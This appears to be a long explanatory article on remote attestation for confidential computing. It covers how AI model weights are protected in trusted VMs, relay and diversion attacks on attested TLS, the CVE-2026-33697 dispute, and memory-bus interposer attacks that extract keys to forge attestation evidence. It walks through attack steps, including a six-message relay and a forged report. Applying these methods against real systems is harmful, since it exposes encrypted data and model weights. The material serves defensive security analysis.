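An eavesdropper who copies the reply cannot use it without the machine's private key. But the key service cannot revoke the file's key after sending it. Unlike a token, which expires after 15 minutes, the file's key works for as long as the file stays encrypted with it.

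A TPM can do something similar without a network. It can "seal" a secret, which means encrypting it so that only that TPM can decrypt it, and only when selected registers hold specified values. A machine that has started a different kernel cannot unseal the secret. A legitimate update can also prevent unsealing, unless the owner seals the secret again for the new values.

Birkholz and colleagues list the protection of AI models among the uses of attestation. The secret here is the model's weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission.

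Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes such a design for Claude models. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and only a small program called the loader can decrypt them. The loader runs in its own VM, and a TPM measures each stage of that VM's start-up. A key server releases the decryption keys only after checking the resulting proof that the VM is running reviewed code with debugging switched off. The rest of the server software can change often, because it sends requests to the loader and never gets the decrypted weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

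Anthropic presents this as early research. The design in the accompanying report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic includes encrypted memory, but Anthropic says methods for sharing encrypted memory with an AI chip are not yet well established. Until they are, Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. An intruder who controlled the hypervisor might therefore be able to read the weights after the loader decrypted them.

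The key server determines which machines count as trusted, so it becomes a target. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that confidential VMs do not stop. Anthropic is exploring having other parties validate the code and run their own key servers.

The problem is harder for Google when it installs its Gemini models on customers' premises, because the customer has the hardware. Google Cloud sets up remote attestation for the confidential VMs that host these models.

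### What a measurement does not show

A measurement identifies the code that a machine loaded, so it does not change if an attacker later exploits a bug to insert code into a running program's memory. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of running memory out of their procedure, treating them as an open research problem. Linux can extend the record beyond the boot process by measuring program files as they start, but this misses an attacker who works entirely inside a running program, because no new file starts. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments in which Ruffin and colleagues found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade this kind of monitoring.

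A matching hash also does not show that the code is safe. If the approved invoicing program has a bug that lets any visitor download all the records, every copy will still pass attestation. Cohere accepts that the code inside its VMs can see customers' messages and therefore has to be trustworthy. It addresses this by publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that outsiders can rebuild the program and compare measurements. They can then inspect the code that is running, although they may still miss a bug.

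Attestation does not show who is giving a program its inputs, or why. Sasaki and colleagues describe this problem in enclaves, which are TEEs that hold only part of an application. An attacker can write a malicious application that loads a genuine enclave and then gives it altered data or calls its functions in the wrong order, and the enclave's evidence will still be valid. *PRA-TLS* adds measurements of the calling application, taken when it calls the enclave. These expose an altered application, but a genuine application will still pass on a harmful request from a user who has permission to make it.

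The measured part may also be smaller than customers assume. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar audited an encrypted AI service available through the platform Venice. The service's gateway built its code each time it started, so the measurement did not identify the exact program that ran. Someone could have added a key for remote administration without the evidence showing it. The measured claims also left out the model's weights and the software that served them. Bednar still considered the attestation substantially better evidence than customers normally get.

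### The gap between check and use

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. In the invoicing example, the issuer relies on a 14:00 check until 14:15. The gap can be longer with the passport model. If the issuer accepts results up to five minutes old and grants a 15-minute token, the program's access may depend on evidence 20 minutes old.

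If someone restarts the VM with altered software during that gap, at 14:01, the private key disappears from memory and the token becomes useless. If an attacker instead takes over the running program, the key is still in memory. The measurement is still `9e41...`, so the attacker also passes the next attestation.

Repeating the attestation more often therefore does not detect this attack, but it limits how long a machine keeps its access after the company changes the policy, for example to withdraw a build or require newer firmware. It can also reveal software that the machine loaded and measured since the last check. To remove an intruder from memory, the company can regularly restart its VMs from a clean image, although the intruder can return if the bug is still there.

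Attesting every request would usually be too slow. Sakurai cites measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 milliseconds for one from a virtual TPM. The delay hardly matters if each machine attests once every 15 minutes, but a fleet of 1,000 machines would then send the verifier 96,000 pieces of evidence a day. If the verifier went down, every machine would lose access within 15 minutes. A shorter interval would make an outage more disruptive because machines would lose access sooner.

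The verifier can judge the age of evidence using a nonce, a signed timestamp or an epoch identifier. A nonce requires an extra message and shows only that the signature is new. The signed measurement may still date from a start-up weeks ago. A timestamp requires a clock that the verifier trusts, and many TEEs have to get the time from outside. An epoch identifier is a value that a central service sends to all parties at intervals, so the verifier doesn't have to track a nonce for each machine. But an attacker who delays these messages to the verifier can make old evidence look current.

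### Keeping the expected values up to date

Every software update changes a measurement. The company has to add the new value to the verifier's policy before it installs the update, or working machines will lose access. Afterwards it has to remove the old value, or an attacker can start the old version and exploit the bug the update fixed. Sasaki and colleagues report that unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms in Ruffin and colleagues' experiments.

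If a machine may run any of three firmware versions, four kernels and five builds of the invoicing program, a single register could have 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 acceptable final values. With a separate register for each component, the verifier needs only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 values. Fedorkow and colleagues give this ability to check each component independently as the reason for having several registers.

Early start-up runs the same code in the same order each time, so the register's final value is predictable. An operating system then starts many programs at once, in an order that varies, so the final value varies too. The verifier therefore has to look up each log entry, which can mean thousands of files. The software's supplier can help by publishing signed lists of expected hashes.

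Anthropic's design reduces this work by keeping the measured loader small and letting it check signatures on the programs that change often, so the key server does not need a new measurement for each of those programs. But whoever controls the signing key can get new code accepted without changing the measurement.

### Dependence on the chip maker

All the verifier's checks depend on the manufacturer's root key. Someone who controlled that key could certify a signing key kept in ordinary software, and evidence signed with it would pass. The manufacturer also supplies firmware that outsiders often cannot inspect. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that attestation can confirm the version of such firmware and that it is genuine, but that outsiders cannot audit it as they can Cohere's own code. When someone compromises a chip, its owner has to report this to the manufacturer, and Sakurai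 warns that revocation may take time.

The manufacturer certifies all its genuine chips, including any an attacker buys. If an attacker runs the approved invoicing image on their own AMD server, the measurement is `9e41...` and the issuer grants a token. The encrypted memory should keep the attacker from reading the customer records, but the records are now on a machine the attacker can open and tamper with. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about company networks, where an employer wants to admit its own laptops but not every healthy laptop of the same make.

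The company can also check that a chip is one of its own. With *TEE Anchor*, it signs a certificate for each processor's permanent identifier, and the verifier compares the certified identifier with the one in the evidence. In Sakurai's tests, this check added about five milliseconds on Intel machines. The company can revoke a certificate as soon as it sells the machine or suspects tampering. The company still depends on the manufacturer, because the verifier learns the chip's identifier from data authenticated with the manufacturer's keys.

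## Relaying genuine evidence from another machine

A verifier can confirm that evidence is genuine, recent and about approved software without knowing which machine sent it. The relying party must also be sure that the attested machine is the one at the other end of its connection.

Suppose a hospital wants a research program to analyse its encrypted patient records. The program runs in a confidential VM at a cloud company, and the hospital will send the decryption key only after checking the VM's evidence. An attacker who can redirect the hospital's network traffic wants that key.

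### The relay in six messages

If the VM's report contains the hospital's nonce but nothing about the connection, the attack is simple:

1. The hospital opens an encrypted connection to what it takes to be the VM and sends the nonce `51d0...`. The connection actually ends at the attacker's computer.
2. The attacker opens a second connection, to the real VM, and sends the same nonce.
3. The VM returns a signed report containing `51d0...`.
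4. The attacker forwards the report to the hospital, which finds the signature, the measurement and the nonce all correct.
5. The hospital sends the decryption key over the first connection, and the attacker reads it.
6. The attacker passes the key on to the VM. The analysis runs as usual, so nobody notices.

An ordinary TLS certificate check would stop this attack at the first message if the attacker had no certificate for the VM's name. But some attested services use self-signed certificates and rely on the evidence instead. Even when a service uses an ordinary certificate, an insider at the cloud company may have access to its private key.

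Putting the hash of the program's public key in the report, as in the invoicing example, stops this relay unless the attacker gets the private key. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) gives two ways this could happen: a bug in the program leaks the key, or someone outside the VM has a copy because they supplied the key while the VM was running. The attacker can then sign the connection with the hospital while the real VM supplies the evidence.

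In a diversion attack, the attacker steers the hospital's connection to a different machine that also runs the approved program. That machine sends its own evidence, which correctly describes the machine at the other end of the connection, whereas in a relay the evidence describes some other machine. Tying evidence more tightly to the connection therefore does not stop a diversion. The hospital needs to check that it has reached the machine it intended, for example by using a certificate of machine ownership. Sakurai argues that a diversion is a threat only if the attacker can physically tamper with the second machine.

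### Evidence before, during or after the handshake

Attested TLS combines remote attestation with TLS, so that a client can check what software is at the other end of an encrypted connection. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity:

```
client to server   ClientHello, with key share g^x
server to client   ServerHello, with key share g^y
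server to client   Certificate
server to client   CertificateVerify (signed with the server's private key)
server to client   Finished
client to server   Finished
client to server   data
```

The client chooses a secret number x and sends the share g^x, and the server does the same with y. Each side can combine its own secret with the other's share to get g^xy, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two shares cannot. Both sides then derive their encryption keys from g^xy and the messages they have exchanged.

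The server can produce its evidence at three points. It can do so before the handshake and put the evidence in its certificate, where it covers the server's TLS key. It can produce the evidence during the handshake and send it with the Certificate message. Or it can finish an ordinary handshake and send the evidence over the encrypted connection, while the client holds back its data until the check is complete. Sardar's slides from April 2026 compare the three:

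| When the server makes evidence | Main change needed | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Certificate authorities or other trusted authorities have to take part | Replay, diversion |
| During the handshake | The TLS protocol itself | Relay, diversion |
| After the handshake | Software that uses the connection | None |

"None" here means that nobody had reported an attack, which is weaker than a proof that none exists.

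### Three levels of binding

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, define three levels to which a design can tie evidence. Each corresponds to a secret that the two sides compute at a later stage of the handshake:

| Level | Secret | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret, g^xy | The two key shares |
| 2 | The client's handshake key, which encrypts its Finished message | All of ClientHello and ServerHello |
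| 3 | The client's application traffic key, which encrypts its data | Every message up to the server's Finished |

A design reaches a level if the following always holds for that level's secret:

```
if    the client accepts evidence E on a connection with secret k
and   the server produced E on a connection with secret k'
then  k = k'
```

In the relay above, the hospital's connection and the VM's connection have different secrets, so the condition fails at every level. A design that reaches level 3 also reaches the other two.

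The hospital needs level 3, because the application traffic key protects the decryption key it is about to send. Evidence sent during the handshake cannot contain anything derived from the traffic key, because that key depends on the message that carries the evidence and on later messages that the server has not yet written. Sardar and colleagues conclude that such evidence can reach level 2 at most. They say the core problem is that the design ties evidence to a server whose identity is unconfirmed, since the client has not yet checked the server's signature.

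### The seven methods in the formal analysis

The security conference ESORICS accepted the paper behind these slides for 2026. Its authors modelled handshake-time attestation in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol by someone who can read, change and send any message. They also considered an attacker who has obtained the server's private TLS key. They tested seven choices of what the server puts into its evidence. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, set out the results for each level:

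| What the evidence contains | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2. A separate attestation nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3. The early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 4. The server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 6. Attestation nonce and public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
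| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Proposed repair | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The early exporter is a value that both sides derive from the ClientHello, which includes the client's key share. An attacker who opens a new connection to the VM sends a different ClientHello, so the VM's evidence will contain the wrong value. Forwarding the hospital's ClientHello does not help, because the attacker does not know x and cannot decrypt the VM's reply. The three methods that use the exporter therefore reach level 1, but not level 2, which also requires agreement on the whole ServerHello.

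The repair ties evidence to the handshake key too. Its authors do not present it as a complete solution. They recommend moving attestation to after the handshake and believe that this alone can reach level 3.

The model covers only connections in which the server proves its identity and the client does not, and it leaves out handshakes based on a key the two sides already share. It also starts from a design in which the researchers had already fixed the known diversion attacks, so that any remaining failure would have another cause.

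### CVE-2026-33697

The researchers reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. It entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 26 March 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the entry covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential VMs. Cocos AI tied its evidence to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection, so anyone who extracted that key could relay or divert a session.

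How serious this is depends on how hard the key is to extract. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says that an attacker needs physical access or an advanced attack on the processor. Sardar and colleagues say that the attack works without physical access, since an ordinary software bug can leak a key. They also point out that Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in TLS software, has the same severity score. Heartbleed let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, whereas a relay against Cocos AI first requires the private key, though a bug like Heartbleed is one way to get it.

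The researchers found the same weakness in other products. By 26 November, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, most of the developers had abandoned handshake-time evidence:

| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Moved to evidence after the handshake in version 0.9.0 |
| Privasys's versions of two TLS libraries | Archived on 4 September; Privasys moved to evidence after the handshake |
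| Confidential Computing Consortium's reference implementation | Archived on 22 July |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Security advisory on 29 July, severity 7.4; still on the researchers' list of vulnerable systems |
| Meta's Private Processing | New specification uses an attestation nonce and the public key; still on the list |

Meta's system originally used only the client's TLS nonce, the first method in the analysis. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it extensively without formal methods and, according to Sardar, missed the problem. The new specification uses the sixth method, which also fails at all three levels in the ProVerif model. However, the researchers included Meta on their own judgement, and the catalogue entry describes only Cocos AI.

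A proposed standard for attested TLS had the same weakness, and its authors withdrew it on 23 July. It was an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards.

The November draft counts 20 published catalogue entries against handshake-time attestation, with scores of up to 9.6. The total includes flaws at every layer of the affected systems, so it is not a count of different relay attacks. The draft is also advocacy by the people who found many of the flaws.

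### The case for evidence in the handshake

Some of the people behind handshake-time attestation have continued with a new design. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) argue that security should not depend on each application's code, which tends to be less secure than widely shared TLS software. With their design, the client knows the server's identity and software state as soon as the handshake ends, and an application needs at most a configuration change. Sardar disagrees on the last point and considers changes above TLS necessary wherever the evidence is carried.

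Their August version changes what the evidence contains. In simplified form, the server now computes:

```
base   = hash(ClientHello ... ServerHello)
binder = hash(base joined with hash(server's public key))
```

The TEE signs the binder as part of its evidence, and the client computes the binder from its own connection. Each side contributes fresh random data to the opening messages, so evidence from one connection does not match another. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that this prevents relays, assuming the TEE generates the server's private key and never releases it.

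Sardar and colleagues object that the binder contains no shared secret. The two opening messages are unencrypted, so anyone who sees them and knows the server's public key can compute the binder. They report that the design still fails at level 3 in their model.

The objection is weaker if the TLS software runs inside the TEE. The TEE then signs a binder only for its own handshake, so an attacker can get a matching binder only by relaying both opening messages unchanged. Those messages include the key shares, so the attacker cannot work out the connection's keys. But in deployments that Sheffer and colleagues call typical, the TLS software runs outside the TEE. A compromised host can then run the handshake itself and ask the TEE to sign the binder. The TEE checks that the binder contains its own public key, but the host still has the connection's encryption keys and can read the data. Sheffer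 and colleagues accept that their binding does not by itself secure TLS software outside the TEE, and that their design still needs formal validation.

The two sides also disagree about which attackers a design must withstand. Sheffer and colleagues assume that the private key stays in the TEE, while Sardar and colleagues want the connection to remain safe after the key leaks. Sakurai excludes leaks caused by program bugs, arguing that TEEs are not meant to prevent them. On that view, a relay against a well-bound design requires a physical attack.

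In March, Reddy (2026), one of Sheffer's co-authors, announced a separate draft on key binding. It addresses cases where a client checks the evidence and the private key independently, which lets an attacker substitute a key or relay the evidence.

Evidence from the handshake describes the machine at that moment, but a connection may stay open for days. The July version of Sheffer and colleagues' draft listed several ways to attest again, including reconnecting or sending new evidence with a later key update. Sardar and colleagues reply that a system able to attest after the handshake could do so immediately, and would then gain nothing from the more complicated handshake. They know of no security property that attesting both during and after the handshake provides but attesting afterwards alone does not. Their argument is strong when connections are long, but weaker for services that open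 a new connection for each task.

The IETF working group that has to choose is SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport). According to Sardar, it is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. On 26 November 2026, the handshake-time draft was at version 09 and still had an individual's name in its document name, so the group had apparently not adopted it. The draft opposing it, at version 67, was also an individual submission and did not represent the group's position.

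### What an endpoint-substitution relay requires

In the hospital example, the attacker reads the request and passes it to the real service, which returns the correct result. Gu and colleagues call this outcome an endpoint-substitution relay. Their analysis from September 2026 identifies two sets of resources that are enough to achieve it:

```
service credential + access to a TEE that the client accepts
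service credential + copied key that the evidence vouches for
```

The service credential is usually the private key for the server's certificate. With the first set, the attacker uses a live TEE that passes the client's checks but lets the attacker see the request. With the second set, the attacker can use any ordinary computer, having copied the key that was supposed to stay in the TEE.

Some designs use one private key for both purposes, so a single theft supplies everything in the second set. Others keep the two apart:

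| Design | Key the attacker must copy | Is the certificate's key enough? | How long the binding lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with a certificate authority | The TLS certificate's key | Yes | Long-lived |
| Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service | The server node's key | No | Until the next renewal |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The node's request-decryption key | No | Until the next renewal |
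| TLS+RA | The secret behind one connection's key share | No | One connection |

TLS+RA, a 2025 design whose authors include Sardar and Sheffer, requires changes to the TLS software. Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, which gives similar protection without those changes. A program in the server's VM watches for each new key share (g^y), checks that it came from a live connection on that VM, and puts its hash in the evidence. On the client's machine, another program lets the ClientHello through, then holds all outgoing traffic until it has verified the evidence. It then stops intervening, and the connection continues as ordinary TLS.

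An attacker who has stolen only the certificate's private key can start a connection with a new key share, but the VM will not attest to that share. If the attacker forwards the VM's share instead, they lack its private value, y. Gu and colleagues prove that the stolen certificate key alone is not enough, provided that y and the resulting encryption keys stay inside the VM, the program that watches for key shares works as specified, and the client sends nothing before both checks pass. The proof does not cover an attacker who controls a TEE that the client accepts, or resumed connections, in which the two sides reuse keys from an earlier session.

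On a VM with a processor from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon, TLSLatch added between 2.9 and 5.8 milliseconds to a one-kilobyte request, depending on the client's operating system. A 64-megabyte transfer took at most 4.6% longer than with plain TLS. The slowdown is much greater on a busy server, because the processor needs about 3.4 milliseconds for each report, which limits TLSLatch to just under 300 new connections a second. With 64 requests running at once, TLSLatch handled 271 a second, compared with about 3,075 for plain TLS.

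A batch mode recovers most of this speed by producing one report for all the connections in a five-second interval. It handled 2,894 requests a second, but the client had to wait more than four seconds on average to confirm the oldest connection in each batch. By then the client had already sent its data, so the hospital would learn too late that its decryption key had gone to the wrong machine.

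### A same-machine check in PRA-TLS

Relays can also happen behind a sound TLS connection when one machine's evidence has several parts. In PRA-TLS, the October 2026 protocol from Sasaki and colleagues, a trusted background program, the daemon, measures the application that calls an enclave and gets a quote from the TPM. The enclave can reach the daemon only through the application, so a malicious application could forward the enclave's request to a healthy machine and return that machine's evidence.

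To detect this, PRA-TLS uses a secret key that the processor derives for enclaves. Two enclaves get the same key only if they run on the same machine and the same developer signed them. The check has three steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the application's enclave, which passes it to the daemon through the application.
2. The daemon collects the evidence and has its own enclave encrypt the nonce with the derived key.
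3. The application's enclave encrypts the nonce with its derived key and compares the results. If the evidence came from another machine, the results differ and the enclave rejects it.

Sasaki and colleagues verified this in Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, and found no successful relay. They assume that the firmware, the Linux kernel and the daemon remain sound, and that nobody physically moves the TPM to another machine. Trusting the kernel is a major concession, since enclaves are meant to protect data even from a hostile operating system. They also model the TLS connection to the verifier as secure from the start, so their result does not settle the dispute over handshake-time evidence.

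The median PRA-TLS handshake took 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 milliseconds for plain TLS. The difference includes the TPM quote, the enclave's own attestation and a new client certificate, which took about 173 milliseconds. Sasaki and colleagues did not measure the same-machine check separately, but it adds little work beyond encrypting a nonce twice.

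## Forging evidence by attacking the hardware

A relay attack needs an uncompromised machine somewhere to produce genuine evidence. An attacker who extracts the key that signs the evidence can forge it without such a machine.

### What an extracted attestation key allows

In the invoicing example, a thief who steals both a token and its bound key can read customer records until 14:15. Suppose another thief has extracted the attestation key from a processor of a type that the verifier accepts. On an ordinary computer, this thief can compose the following report:

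```
measurement   9e41...
debugging     off
firmware      23
report data   (issuer's nonce) (hash of the thief's public key)
signature     (by the extracted key)
```

The report passes every check although the invoicing program never ran, so the issuer ties a new token to the thief's own key. The thief can repeat this whenever a token expires. By changing the measurement, they can also deceive other services that accept the same make of processor, including key services that release decryption keys. The extracted key can come from a chip the thief bought.

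### Three attacks on encrypted memory

A server processor encrypts a TEE's memory, but the encrypted data travels to and from the memory modules over wires called the memory bus. Someone with physical access can insert a device, called an interposer, that reads or alters this traffic.

Reading encrypted memory is useful because current server processors encrypt it deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext (the encrypted form of the data). An observer can therefore recognise repeated values, and can work out which value each ciphertext stands for if there are only a few possibilities. A signing program handles its private key in small pieces, and recognisable ciphertexts can reveal those pieces.

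Intel's earlier protection for PCs did not have this weakness, but it covered at most 512 MB of memory. Intel changed the design to cover up to a terabyte on servers, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *Poster*, a short summary of their TEE.fail attack.

Researchers published three interposer attacks in autumn 2025. Two, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, on servers with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers WireTap, and KU Leuven describes Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. The third, TEE.fail, extended the WireTap method to the newer DDR5 memory.

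| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Technologies attacked | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads traffic | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

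WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes. The researchers used forged evidence to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain for private data, and received the secret seed that its nodes share.

Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can read or replace protected data through an address of their own. BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team, did this too, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The Battering RAM device behaves normally while the machine starts and begins redirecting addresses later, its designers told The Hacker News (2025).

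TEE.fail produced the most serious result for attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a provisioning certification key from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", the highest status. An Intel machine uses this key to certify its attestation keys, so they could certify keys they had made themselves and sign any SGX or TDX report. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as "UpToDate".

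On AMD machines, TEE.fail extracted a signing key that belonged to a program inside a confidential VM, but not AMD's attestation key. AMD's reports come from a separate security processor, whereas Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, so TEE.fail allowed forged evidence only on Intel machines. The three attacks exposed customers' data on both makes.

### Evidence from someone else's GPU

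With forged Intel reports, Chuang and colleagues could also present an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They did not need NVIDIA's signing key, because the attestation was genuine.

They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection, so an operator could have read every prompt that users believed to be confidential.

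### The dispute over physical access

Neither manufacturer treats these attacks as flaws to fix in existing chips. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), ruled out mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) declined to issue vulnerability catalogue entries for WireTap and Battering RAM. It said its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

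An older Intel white paper on TDX was more encouraging. It listed capturing and aliasing memory contents among the "limited forms" of physical attack that TDX helps defend against, and excluded only replay.

Chuang and colleagues object that the manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. One of their examples is BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX and processes millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

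The manufacturers published the limits of their encryption, but a relying party cannot act on them because ordinary evidence does not show where a machine is. For example, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that anyone can run Google's published VM firmware on a server in a basement and get TDX evidence that looks the same as evidence from Google's data centre.

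### Guarded data centres and open networks

Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. An outsider would struggle to attach a device to a server there, and an insider would risk leaving traces or being reported by colleagues. But the TEE.fail attack takes only about 15 minutes, so the protection depends almost entirely on controlling who can reach the machines.

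A network that admits anyone's hardware has no such control. An attacker can buy a server, attack it at home and join with evidence that passes every check. In Secret Network, all the validating machines share one master key, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking a single machine. Adding independent operators helps a network catch wrong results, because one honest machine can expose a discrepancy, but it also gives attackers more machines from which to steal a shared secret.

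WireTap recommended that such networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had admission controls or added them. Secret Network now lets machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without individual approval, because Azure signs a statement that the machines are its own. Other machines need to be on an approved list or be voted in.

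Relying on TEEs in the cloud still means trusting the large cloud companies to control physical access to the servers. A TEE can keep out a remote intruder, or an administrator who controls the hypervisor but cannot open the server. That is a real improvement for a hospital that rents machines from a reputable cloud company, but it is not enough for a network of strangers who each keep a server at home.

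### Proving who owns the machine

A relying party that wants to admit only guarded machines needs proof of who controls them. AMD lets cloud providers supply this proof with a provider-specific signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. AMD keeps a secret seed for each registered provider and, at the provider's request, derives a key from it for a particular machine. The machine signs its reports with this key instead of its chip's own, and AMD's certificate ties the key to the provider. Sakurai doubts that AMD's rules let other kinds of organisation use the system.

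Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, is meant for any owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that contains a machine's identifier, the owner's name and the period for which the statement is valid. The verifier compares the identifier with the one in the machine's evidence. If they match, it passes the owner's name to the relying party, which decides whether to trust that owner. Someone other than the owner may sign the statement, so the relying party also needs a policy about which signers to accept.

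*Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced that the first release of the company's tool could extract identifiers from a machine's certificates and reports. By July 2026 Intel had open-source tools for creating and checking the statements. A hosting company could use them to vouch for its servers without building a proprietary attestation service like those of the large clouds.

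Data Center Execution Assurance uses a TPM as a second source of evidence. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, built it on Google Cloud for customers who rent a whole physical server:

1. Google certifies the permanent key of the server's TPM, which shows that the server is one of Google's.
2. When the server starts, the processor measures the hypervisor and a software TPM into the physical TPM's registers. The software TPM can use its signing key only if those registers hold the approved values.
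3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the software TPM's public key in its own processor-signed report.
4. The verifier checks the report and the TPM's quote, confirms that the key's hash matches, and compares the start-up measurements that appear in both.

This also provides evidence about the hypervisor, which a statement of ownership alone does not. Rezabek and colleagues prove that their design stops an attacker from combining evidence from two machines, but they assume nobody can forge the processor's signature. An attacker with an extracted Intel key might rent a genuine Google server, collect a quote from its TPM and forge a report containing the matching hash. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check that the processor named in the report's certificate belongs to Google.

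### TEE Anchor's chip check

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, consists of that processor check alone and needs no TPM. Suppose the invoicing company wants to accept only its own servers, one of which has a processor with the identifier `44d9...`. The company first registers the server:

1. An administrator obtains a certificate or report from the server and verifies it with the chip maker's root key.
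2. The administrator extracts the identifier. Intel puts it in the certificate for the machine's key, while AMD puts it in the report.
3. The company signs its own certificate for `44d9...`, which also states the type of TEE, and publishes it.

When a program on the server later asks for a token, the verifier does the following:

1. It carries out the usual attestation and stops if the evidence fails.
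2. It extracts the chip identifier from the evidence it has just verified.
3. It checks the company's certificate against the company's root key and, if the company publishes a revocation list, checks that too.
4. It compares the identifier and TEE type in the company's certificate with those in the evidence, and accepts the machine only if both match.

An extracted key does not let an attacker choose the chip identifier, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. If the attacker's own processor is `e07b...`, the check works out as follows:

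| Evidence presented | Identifier | Result of the chip check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine report from the company's server | `44d9...` | Accepted |
| Genuine report from the attacker's server | `e07b...` | Rejected |
| Report forged with a key from the attacker's server | `e07b...` | Rejected |
| Report forged with a key from the company's server | `44d9...` | Accepted |
| Genuine report relayed from the company's server | `44d9...` | Accepted |

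Only physical security can prevent the forgery in the fourth row. Sakurai assumes that an attacker cannot touch the company's servers, in the building or in transit. A dishonest supplier could extract a key before delivery, so Sakurai suggests resetting each machine's attestation data when it arrives, where the hardware allows it. A different check, such as the one that ties the report to the sender's key, still has to reject the relay in the last row.

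Sakurai chose the chip identifier because a certificate for the attestation key would need replacing at every security update. The check added about five milliseconds, which was 36% of the time the usual check took on Intel TDX but only 4.5% on SGX, where the usual check called a remote Microsoft service. Registering a machine took between 5.7 and 7.1 milliseconds. These figures leave out the time to produce and send the report, so the relative overhead in practice is smaller. The tests on Arm's equivalent technology used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

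### Revoking a leaked key

Extracting a key doesn't change the evidence it signs, and the machine it came from can keep working normally. The verifier therefore usually depends on someone else to discover and report the leak. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes an Intel service from which verifiers can download certificates, revocation lists and information about current platform versions. Once Intel adds a machine's certificate to a revocation list, verifiers will reject all evidence that relies on that certificate, genuine or forged, but only after they download the new list.

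Rejecting new evidence does not stop a thief who already holds tokens tied to the thief's own key, because those tokens will pass every possession check until they expire. The issuer has to cancel them, along with any stored attestation results that rely on the leaked key, so it needs a record of which chip's evidence supported each token. If a key service released a decryption key to the thief, the owner has to encrypt the file it protects again with a new key, although the thief can still open old copies.

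When the cause is a software flaw, the manufacturer can release an update with a higher version number, and the verifier can refuse older versions. AMD has responded this way to several attacks on SEV-SNP, including two from 2026. Fabricked misdirects data inside the processor during start-up, and StackWarp corrupts the execution of programs in a VM. An update does not stop an interposer attack, because the attacker can use the same device to extract the new keys.

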